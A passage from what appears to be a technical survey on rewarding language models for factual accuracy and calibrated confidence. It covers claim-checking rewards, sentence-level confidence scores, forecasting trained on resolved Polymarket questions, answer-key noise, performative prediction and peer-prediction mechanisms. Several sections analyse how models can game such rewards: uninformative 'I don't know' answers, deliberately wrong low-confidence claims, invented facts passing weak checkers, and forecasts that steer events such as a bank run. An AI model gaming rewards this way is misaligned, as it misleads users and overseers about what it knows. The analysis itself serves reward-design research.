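| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the highest precision but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that this version's answers contained more general statements, which were true but less relevant. Their main model, which was rewarded for precision and relevance but not detail, still made 23% more supported claims than the original, perhaps partly because of the smoothed denominator. Preference training with DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

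*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scores the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims. A model compares the answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the average share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% after training on VeriScore. In biographies, the trained model mostly dropped false claims, since the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

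This result depends on not fully optimising the reward. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets a reward of 1, which is at least as high as the reward for any uncertain claim. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set that penalty's coefficient to 0.001 in one test, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the coefficient prevented this. They also stopped training if performance on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

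A later rerun was less encouraging. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with both kinds of reward and measured average F1 on five benchmarks:

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | No-contradiction reward | Marked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
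| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

With the no-contradiction reward, Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. If the model had kept its correct claims and dropped more than half of the others, F1 should have risen clearly. The two studies used different training questions and checkers, so the earlier finding may hold only in particular settings.

The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own method, which uses supervised fine-tuning. They checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning and marked the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften anything that rested on unreliable steps, and the model learned to produce both the marks and the cautious answer. The rewriting alone raised the precision of a sample of answers from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model can still consider a doubtful date while reasoning and leave it out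 of the answer.

### A confidence for each sentence

Instead of dropping doubtful claims, a model can label them. In *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A checker gives each sentence a factuality score $f$ between 0 and 1, and the reward averages a rescaled version of

$$f\ln c+(1-f)\ln(1-c)$$

over the sentences, where $c$ is the confidence divided by 10. This is the logarithmic score, extended to partly true sentences. It is linear in $f$, so the best confidence to report is the expected value of $f$. A confidence of 0.5 can therefore mean that the sentence is half right or that the model is unsure about all of it.

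Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about people and things that chatbot users had mentioned, then also tested it on other subjects. On biographies, the rank correlation between confidence and factuality was 0.01 when they only prompted the original model and 0.69 after reinforcement learning. The Brier score fell from 0.209 to 0.101. A method that compares several sampled answers had a correlation of 0.64 and took about 20 times as long.

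This reward does not penalise false sentences if their confidence is low. Tan and colleagues showed that a logarithmic score alone can teach a model to give deliberately wrong short answers, and the same incentive exists here. Zhang and colleagues added smaller rewards for informativeness and format, and report that answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies the logarithmic score to medical reports, either sentence by sentence or once per report, and likewise aims only to improve the confidences.

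### Claims and confidence in one reward

Liu and Wang tried to improve the claims and their confidences together. Their model lists its claims with a confidence $p_k$ for each, and a checker labels each claim $z_k=1$ or 0. The joint reward was

$$\sum_k\left[z_k+1-(z_k-p_k)^2-\epsilon\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the cost per claim. After training, about 95% of the confidences were above 0.9. Liu and Wang explain that sampled answers contain different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims are right, and the confidences get little useful feedback.

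They got better results by training the confidences and the claims separately. They first built pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidences, and used DPO to favour the better-matched confidences. They then trained the claims with the reward $F-0.6T$, applying it only to the words of the claims. On FactBench, a set of difficult user questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.621 for the best joint version. Accuracy was about the same, at 84.4% and 83.9%.

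The joint reward also failed to discourage weak claims, because the 1 added in its formula more than offsets the penalty meant to do so. With the penalty of 0.6 used in the main experiments, a claim with probability $q$ of being right earns $q^2+0.4$ on average if the model states its confidence honestly. Even a false claim earns 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of 0. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a better-designed joint reward would fail.

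The separated method raised the accuracy of claims in biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Liu and Wang checked the claims their trained model listed, but for the original model they checked claims extracted from its prose. Calibration in biographies did not improve, with an ECE of 0.189 after training compared with 0.124 for the original model's token probabilities.

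### Learning about steps from the final answer

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, and for a mathematical solution the answer key may cover only the final answer. Wu and colleagues had a model state its confidence in each part of its solution, combined these confidences into one number, and scored it against whether the final answer was correct.

They tried two ways of combining the parts' confidences. The first, multiplying them, is correct if errors are independent and the answer is right exactly when every part is right, but in practice errors cluster. If a model gives 0.8 to each of ten parts, the product is about 0.11, which may suit a solution that is probably wrong but overstates the reliability of its parts. The second is to take the lowest confidence, which encourages the model to find the weakest part.

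GPT-5 then judged the individual claims in solutions to very hard problems. Training with the product raised AUROC from 0.617 to 0.741 and lowered the smoothed calibration error from 0.456 to 0.311. Training with the minimum raised AUROC to 0.788 and lowered the error to 0.258.

Neither method is a proper score for the separate claims. Under the product, confidences of 0.8 and 0.8 get the same score as 1 and 0.64. Under the minimum, raising any confidence except the lowest doesn't change the score. The model's ability to tell good steps from bad ones must therefore come partly from earlier training. The approach also needs a final answer that depends on the steps, so it doesn't work for a biography, which has no such answer.

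### Scoring a paragraph through its reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoid splitting the text during training. They call a model linguistically calibrated, relative to a particular reader, if its text leads that reader to make calibrated forecasts. Training follows these steps:

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer, and have a language model turn it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
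2. Have the model being trained write the paragraph.
3. Give the paragraph and the original question to a reader, who assigns probabilities to possible answers.
4. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

Proper scoring rules need a probability for each claim. Ordinary prose does not give one, so here the reader assigns it. The model scores best when its wording leads the reader to the probabilities that the model's own information supports.

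In the library example, suppose 1931 has a 0.3 chance and seven other years have 0.1 each. A paragraph that gives the reader exactly these probabilities scores −1.97 on average. If confident wording leads the reader to give 1931 a 90% chance and split the rest evenly among the other seven years, the average is −3.01. If the paragraph omits the date and the reader spreads the probability evenly over 50 years that include these eight, the score is −3.91. A paragraph that says only "in the 1930s" scores −2.30 if all eight years fall in that decade and the reader treats its ten years as equally likely. The same score therefore penalises overconfidence, omission and vagueness, and gives no credit for irrelevant facts.

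It does so only for the questions that the reader faces, so a false claim is not penalized if no question touches on it. In this training, each request came from the same question that the reader would answer.

Before reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs on a topic, had another model summarise them and give each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on the summaries. For speed, a trained model acted as the reader during reinforcement learning. The finished model was much better calibrated than one trained only for correctness on the same questions, with similar or better accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia and simulated readers on science questions.

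It also held for the individual claims in biographies, which the model had not trained on. Some of the accuracy gain there came from less precise claims. One sample biography hedges between Ireland and Scotland as the birthplace of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne. He was born in South Africa, so a reader who relied on that hedge would give the right answer no probability.

### What "probably" means to different readers

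This kind of calibration holds only for the reader the model was trained with. If that reader halves every percentage, the model will learn to write "60%" for a claim that has a 30% chance of being true. A person who takes the number literally would then think the claim twice as likely as it is.

Calibration is harder when a model expresses confidence in words, because readers interpret them differently. Suppose one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 80%. If 70% of the claims marked "probably" are true, the first reader is underconfident by 10 points and the second is overconfident by 10. Their average forecast matches the true rate, but no rule for using the word can make both readers calibrated. Numbers reduce the disagreement, though people may still discount them.

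To score phrases in biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude 2 a short list of expressions with consensus probabilities from a 1990 study of human readers, and let it estimate probabilities for other phrases. A consensus value describes a typical reader and doesn't show how much readers differ. The people who tested the trivia paragraphs were also told to ignore what they already knew, which real readers would not do.

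### When the checker is the source of truth

A claim-level reward depends on the facts only through the documents that the search returns and the model that reads them. If no web page gives the library's opening year, a checker that requires support will reject 1931 even if it is right, and one that looks for contradictions will accept it even if it is wrong. The first checker teaches a model to leave out poorly documented facts, and the second lets it invent them.

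The way developers gather documents can also introduce bias. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages per question before training, using a recorded answer from an OpenAI model as the search query. These pages are most likely to cover what that answer mentioned, so an invented detail about another aspect of the topic is more likely to pass.

Like any model judge, the checker may share the trained model's mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a copy of the model being trained labelled the sentences. The copy had evidence to read, and GPT-4o did the final testing, but a copy may misread a passage in the same way as the original. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and testing to avoid rewarding one checker's quirks. Both sets of models relied on Google Search, however, so an error common to many web pages would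 raise both the training reward and the test score. The team did not have people verify the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

Tan and colleagues warn that these errors also affect confidence scores. If the only page about the library has the wrong year, a model can get a high score by stating that year with high confidence.

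## Forecasts and other answers that arrive late or with noise

Developers can check a model's forecast only after the outcome is known. They can then train on it without a human judge, because a proper scoring rule needs only the stated probability and the outcome. Besides arriving late, outcomes depend partly on chance, and people sometimes record them wrongly.

### Training on resolved questions

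Waiting months for each reward would make training very slow, so developers usually train on events that have already happened and hide everything published after the forecast date from the model. Many of the questions come from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. A share there pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 others that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. The model saw headlines from before the forecast date and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The researchers then tested it on 1,265 later questions:

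| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap in Brier score between the model and the market. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the logarithmic score and 5,120 generated questions to train Qwen3-32B. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. A model with seven times as many parameters but without this training had a Brier score of 0.211. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained models on open-ended news questions and found that the gains in calibration carried over to other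 benchmarks.

In later work, the model also learns to look for evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GLM-4.5-Air search a news archive and forecast each event at several dates before it resolved. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when it trained on only one date per event. (These scores add up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes, and equal probabilities would score 0.771.) The crowd still did much better, giving the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the trained model did (geometric mean).

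Ye and colleagues also compared the trained and untrained models on the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the improvement came from judging the evidence better.

A model can beat another model and still forecast poorly. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to search and forecast. It beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored better still, at 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with market prices between 10% and 90%, yet the market scored 0.189 on them. Training improved calibration more clearly, cutting the ECE from 0.185 to 0.128.

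### Keeping the outcome hidden

A model can do well on questions about past events by finding the outcome instead of forecasting it. Its pretraining data may contain the answer, so researchers choose questions that resolved after the model's release or the end of its training data. Web searches are harder to control because pages can change after publication or carry the wrong date. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results and lines of text dated after the cutoff, and used Claude Haiku to check whether each remaining result revealed the outcome. Chandak and colleagues searched a stored collection of news instead of the live web.

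The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. If researchers collect resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a mayor will resign before December, the mayor must have resigned, because the question could not resolve to "no" until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also trained on each question only once, in order of date, because on a second pass the model would start to memorize the outcomes.

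### One outcome is a noisy label

Suppose a model forecasts whether the town council will close the library this year, and the available evidence supports a probability of 30%. If the council closes it, a forecast of 90% scores better than the honest 30%. The honest forecast scores better only on average, over many such questions.

One can estimate how many questions that takes. Under the Brier score, forecasting 0.3 instead of $c$ gains $(c-0.3)^2$ on average, but the gain on a single question has a standard deviation of $2\,|c-0.3|\sqrt{0.21}$. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, the number of independent questions has to be about

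$$\frac{16\times 0.21}{(c-0.3)^2}.$$

That means 84 questions to tell 0.3 from 0.5, and more than 1,300 to tell 0.3 from 0.35. Sampling more forecasts of the same question does not reduce this noise, because they all share one outcome. For the same reason, the 3,965 training tasks in AlphaBet contain at most 1,028 independent outcomes.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) measured how much such noise hurts training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In another, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0, so an answer of 30 became 100 three times in ten. After 512 examples, a small model gave the right answer about 75% of the time with the exact labels and about 65% with the random ones. Rewarding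 only the format of the response gave about 67.5%, so the random labels had taught the model nothing useful about the problems.

Levy then used Polymarket prices instead of outcomes as labels. The trained models came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But this reward depends on the event only through the traders, so if they are wrong, the model learns to repeat their mistake.

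In a note from October 2026, Levy says that dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO probably weakened the outcome-based results. Ye and colleagues work out what this division does when there are several possible outcomes. If $q_k$ is the honest probability of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores when $k$ happens, each update aims instead for probabilities proportional to

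$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With two outcomes, this is the familiar drift towards 0 or 1: for forecasts clustered around an honest 0.3, the target is about 0.16.

Turtel and colleagues saw this effect in training. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened probability scores but left the accuracy of the model's top choice about the same.

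### Replacing the outcome with a past win rate

Singh and colleagues studied forecasts made during NFL (American football) games. At each play, the model estimates the chance that the team with the ball will win. Training on the Brier score for the actual result made calibration worse. All the forecasts in a game are scored against the same final result, so a single upset affects many of them.

They replaced the result with the share of past games won by teams in a similar position. If such teams won 300 of 1,000 earlier games, the target is 0.3 instead of 1 or 0, and its standard deviation falls from about 0.46 to about 0.014. The best forecast stays the same if the past games are comparable. But if the description of the game leaves out something important, such as an injury to the quarterback, the target will be wrong for that game.

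Ordinary training also made the model's written reasoning incoherent. Reinforcement learning normally makes every token of a high-scoring response more likely, so a lucky forecast can reinforce a bad argument. Singh and colleagues prevented this by either having the model give a probability without reasoning or applying a gradient mask, which leaves the reasoning tokens out of the update. With the mask, the model's reasoning still supported its forecasts.

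The 7-billion-parameter model, when it predicted directly, was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than an untrained frontier model. However, its Brier score was no better than the frontier model's or that of an estimate from a table of past results. The 7-billion-parameter model may therefore have learned little more than the table contained. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining lead to live information from the game.

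Past win rates exist only for events that recur in similar form. A council's decision about a library has few close precedents, so developers have to use its single outcome and collect many different questions.

### Errors in the answer key

Random outcomes leave the best forecast unchanged, but wrongly recorded ones do not. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the labels is flipped at random. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then marked right with probability

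$$p(1-e)+(1-p)\,e=p(1-2e)+e .$$

A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for stating this number instead of $p$:

| True chance of being right | Best report, 2% of labels flipped | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The errors pull every report towards 0.5. A developer who knows $e$ can undo this by converting a stated confidence $c$ into $(c-e)/(1-2e)$, as long as $e$ is the same for all questions and below one half.

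One kind of error is often more common than the other. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, the best report is $a+p(1-a-b)$. An answer key with the wrong year for the library rejects the right year, but it accepts a wrong year only if the model gives the same one. So $a$ is close to zero, and with $b=0.1$ the best report for 1931 falls from 0.3 to about 0.27.

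A plain correctness reward tolerates random errors better. On average, a right answer earns $1-b$ and a wrong one earns $a$, so right answers still earn more if $1-a-b$ is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise mainly slows learning when $1-a-b$ is positive, but wrong answers take over when it is negative. In the paper's programming experiments with artificial errors, training changed from learning to failure at the predicted point. A model trained with a noisy answer key can therefore still learn which answer to give, even though the noise makes its stated confidence wrong.

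Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate language model determined the outcomes of the training questions by searching later news, and the researchers discarded uncertain cases. They treat the remaining mistakes as noise. But if that model tended to answer "no" when it found little coverage, training would teach the forecaster to give obscure events too low a probability.

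Even experts make mistakes in answer keys. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the physicists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answers matched all the solutions that the physicists corrected, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two questions also did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers changed the grading key to accept the different choices that models had made.

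Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. If the model is right 60% of the time, only about 6% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it is right 98% of the time, about two thirds are. A correctness reward would then penalise right answers more often than wrong ones, though right answers would still receive a higher reward on average. Rechecking only the questions on which the model and the key disagree misses any on which they share an error.

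### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules also assume that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption fails when people act on a forecast, for example when a published warning about a bank leads customers to withdraw their money.

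In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), $f(c)$ is the chance of the event once the forecast $c$ is published. A forecast is accurate if it is a fixed point, meaning $f(c)=c$. But the forecaster maximises its expected score, and the forecast that does so is usually not a fixed point.

Suppose the chance of a run on the bank is $f(c)=0.24+0.2\,c$. A forecast of 30% is accurate, because $0.24+0.2\times0.3=0.3$. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.21. A forecast of 23.3% lowers the chance of a run to 28.7% and has a penalty of about 0.207. It is less accurate but scores better, because an event further from 50% is easier to predict. The incentive grows with the forecast's influence:

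| Rise in the chance of a run per extra point of forecast | Accurate forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Actual chance after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 points | 30% | 27.5% | 29.8% |
| 0.2 points | 30% | 23.3% | 28.7% |
| 0.4 points | 30% | 0% | 18% |

In the previous example, the forecaster at least makes the run less likely. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run is a curved function of the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance. But a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score, and it raises the chance of a run to about 95%. Training on that score would reward a forecaster for causing the run.

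The size of the error follows from the convex curve $G$ behind the scoring rule. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives, for any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

$$c-f(c)=f'(c)\,\frac{G'(c)}{G''(c)} .$$

The error is therefore small if the forecast has little influence, or if the curve bends sharply compared with its slope. With two outcomes, developers can choose a curve that makes the error as small as they like, if the forecast's influence is bounded. For instance, $G(c)=e^{kc}$ gives an error of $f'(c)/k$. But at $k=10$ the curve bends about 22,000 times as sharply at 1 as at 0, so the rewards would be very uneven and hard to train on. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in this way when there are more than two outcomes.

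Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs rules for two outcomes that discourage manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

Developers can also remove the forecaster's incentive to steer events by making each training update treat the outcome as fixed and ignore the forecast's effect on it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts. Training on resolved questions meets this condition because a new forecast cannot change a past event. Live training environments such as *FutureWorld* (2026), which take rewards from real events as they happen, could violate this condition if people saw the forecasts and acted on them. When several forecasts are self-fulfilling, accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish.

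### Markets that settle on a later forecast

Some questions will not resolve for decades, and others never will, such as how many jobs a past policy created. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying forecasters according to a later forecast by someone who has seen more information. Their market works as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, has some private information and states a probability.
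2. After every forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability $\alpha$.
3. The last $k$ participants receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is paid for improving on the forecast just before theirs, with the final forecast standing in for the outcome.

If the previous forecast was $c_{t-1}$, the new one is $c_t$ and the final one is $r$, the payment is

$$r\ln\frac{c_t}{c_{t-1}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-c_t}{1-c_{t-1}} .$$

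Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.3 gains about 0.17 if the market ends at 0.2 and loses about 0.17 if it ends at 0.6. If everyone repeats the same number, the only payments are the flat fees.

Honest reporting maximizes a participant's expected payment because a rational participant expects later, better-informed forecasts to equal their own on average. A participant who expected a higher number would already have raised their forecast. The payment is linear in $r$, so its expected value is the same as if the outcome replaced $r$.

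However, each forecast influences later ones, so someone might gain by misleading the person who forecasts last. The flat fees address this by ensuring that at least $k$ people, each with their own information, forecast after anyone whose payment depends on the final forecast. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $k=5$, a participant has about a 77% chance of being paid by the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if $k$ is large enough, honest reporting is strictly the best reply when everyone else is honest.

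The proof needs strong assumptions. Participants must be fully rational, care only about their average payment, start from the same prior probabilities, and know all this about each other. Enough of them must be informed, and different private information must lead to different forecasts, so that others can work out what a participant knows. Given the true answer, each person's information must be independent of everyone else's. This fails if participants all read the same wrong web page about the library, and the final forecast may then reward the error.

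*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classifies this design as sequential peer prediction and doubts that an ordinary market would work if it settled at its own final price. It discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the actual results to determine their payments, so their success is weak evidence of how people would trade if they knew that their payments depended only on other traders' opinions.

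## How peer prediction pays for honesty without an answer key

Self-resolving markets pay forecasters according to a later forecast. They are a form of peer prediction, a family of mechanisms that score each report against other people's reports. Economists and computer scientists designed these mechanisms for people who review products, grade one another's essays or answer surveys. The goal is to make honesty each person's best strategy when everyone else is honest. A developer with no answer key could use the same scores as a training reward.

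### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards people when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in the ESP Game, where two players label the same image and score if their labels match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* explains that the game banned some words and paired players at random for each image to make collusion harder. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, note that such games have worked very well in practice, seemingly without the assumptions that more elaborate mechanisms need.

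Output agreement discourages people from reporting what only they know. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably will. Or suppose a plaque on the town library says it opened in 1931, but one resident has read the council minutes and knows it opened in 1934. If she is paid for matching another resident's answer, she should say 1931.

The same thing can happen when nobody has special knowledge. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good product pleases 85% of buyers while a bad one pleases 45%. A displeased buyer concludes that the product is probably bad, but still sees a 0.54 probability that the next buyer will be pleased. If she earns 1 point for matching the next buyer's rating, she earns an average of 0.46 points by honestly giving a negative rating and 0.54 by lying and giving a positive one.

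### Scoring a forecast of someone else's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this problem with proper scoring rules. The numbers above come from their example. Their mechanism has three steps:

1. Each buyer rates the product as positive or negative.
2. The operator uses Bayes' rule to turn that rating into a forecast of another buyer's rating. A positive rating implies a 71% chance that the other buyer's rating is positive, and a negative rating implies a 54% chance.
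3. The operator scores the forecast against the other buyer's actual rating and pays the first buyer the score.

With the logarithmic score, the payments are:

| Buyer's rating | Other buyer's rating is positive | Other buyer's rating is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Negative | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A displeased buyer now expects a payment of −0.69 for an honest rating and −0.76 for a false one. She still thinks the other buyer's rating will probably be positive, but she puts the chance at 54%, and a positive rating from her would be scored as a 71% forecast. A negative rating earns more when the other buyer disagrees, because the forecast behind it slightly favours a positive rating, so the payment does not simply reward agreement.

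The argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule, provided that different experiences lead to different forecasts of the other person's report. Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by coincidence. The operator can multiply every payment by a constant to make careful evaluation worth the effort, and add another constant so that nobody loses money. Neither change removes the incentive to be honest.

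But to compute the forecasts, the operator must know how common good products are and how often good and bad ones please buyers, and the buyers must agree with those figures. A website with a long history of ratings could estimate these figures. A buyer with other information about her peers may still want to lie. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who can guess how the computer scientists will judge a proposal. The resident who read the council minutes is in a similar position, because she also knows what the plaque says. If she expects the other resident to have read only the plaque, her best answer is the one that leads to a forecast of 1931.

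### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to do without the operator's prior knowledge in 2004. His mechanism, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. In the form given by Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, the score for answer $k$ is

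$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. A proper scoring rule separately rewards accurate predictions.

The displeased buyer expects a higher score if she rates honestly. She expects 46% of buyers to be displeased. Other displeased buyers will predict 46% too, but pleased buyers will predict only 29%, so she expects an average prediction of about 37%. She therefore expects negative ratings to be more common than predicted and positive ones less common. With a large number of buyers, her expected score is about 0.15 for a negative rating and −0.19 for a positive one. A pleased buyer expects positive ratings to be more common than predicted, so her expected score is higher for a positive rating.

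This reasoning requires people to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign expected more of their fellow students to be willing than unwilling students did. The proof also requires everyone to start from the same prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, so people with the same opinion should make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that these predictions vary considerably in practice. The original version also needs many respondents and a fixed list of answers, but later versions for yes-or-no questions work with as few as three people.

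The truth serum can reward knowledge that few people have. Suppose 30 of 100 residents have read the minutes. They answer 1934 and correctly predict that 30% will give that answer. The other 70 trust the plaque, answer 1931 and predict that only 5% will say 1934. The answer 1934 scores 1.25 and 1931 scores −0.21, although 1931 is more than twice as common. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page calls knowing what other people know "meta-knowledge" and lists medical diagnosis and political forecasting among the applications. But the scores would be the same if the 30 residents had answered 1934 because of a false rumour that they knew most people had not heard.

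### Agreement beyond chance

Other mechanisms ask for no predictions and instead compare reports on many questions. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013 for questions with two possible answers, and Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended it to more answers in 2016. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the payment to person $i$ for question $j$ as

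$$\mathbb{1}\{r_{ij}=r_{i'j}\}-\sum_s F_i(s)\,F_{i'}(s).$$

The first term is 1 if person $i$ and a peer $i'$ give the same report. In the second term, $F_i(s)$ and $F_{i'}(s)$ measure how often each of them gives answer $s$ on other questions, with a separate set of questions for each person. The sum estimates how often their reports would match if the reports had nothing to do with the question.

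Suppose the buyers rate many products. A displeased buyer who gives an honest negative rating matches her peer 46% of the time. Only 35% of all ratings are negative, so she gains 0.11 on average compared with chance. A false positive rating would match 54% of the time, but 65% of all ratings are positive, so she would lose 0.11 on average. Always giving a positive rating earns nothing if her peer does the same, because they would then match 100% of the time by chance alone.

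The operator does not need to know any probabilities in advance, but it needs many similar questions, and people must use the same strategy on all of them. With more than two answers, this formula favours honesty only if a person's experience makes the matching report from a peer more likely, relative to its usual frequency, than any other report. A five-star scale might violate this condition. If a four-star experience raises the chance of a peer's five-star rating more than that of a four-star rating, the formula encourages people to exaggerate.

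### Shared information and truth

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck generalised these mechanisms by paying people for the mutual information between their reports, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) gives the example of hospitals that label medical images and receive payments based on the mutual information between their labels. A hospital can't increase this mutual information by randomising its labels, merging categories or ignoring the images, because processing can't create information.

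Here is how this works for two reporters who judge claims such as "The library opened before 1932". Half the claims are true. Each reporter sees the truth with 80% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. So both say "true" with probability 0.34, both say "false" with probability 0.34, and each of the two ways to disagree has probability 0.16. If the reports were unrelated, all four probabilities would be 0.25. The mutual information is

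$$\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=0.68\log_2\frac{0.34}{0.25}+0.32\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.25}\approx0.096\text{ bits}.$$

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The table compares honest reports with some alternatives:

| What the reporters do | Reports that are right | Agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 80% | 68% | 0.18 | 0.096 bits |
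| Both always say "true" | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers | 20% | 68% | 0.18 | 0.096 bits |
| Only one reverses | 80% and 20% | 32% | −0.18 | 0.096 bits |
| Both copy one source that is 80% accurate | 80% | 100% | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Both say "true" if the claim has an even number of letters | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 1 bit |

(The last row assumes that half the claims have an even number of letters, whether or not they are true.)

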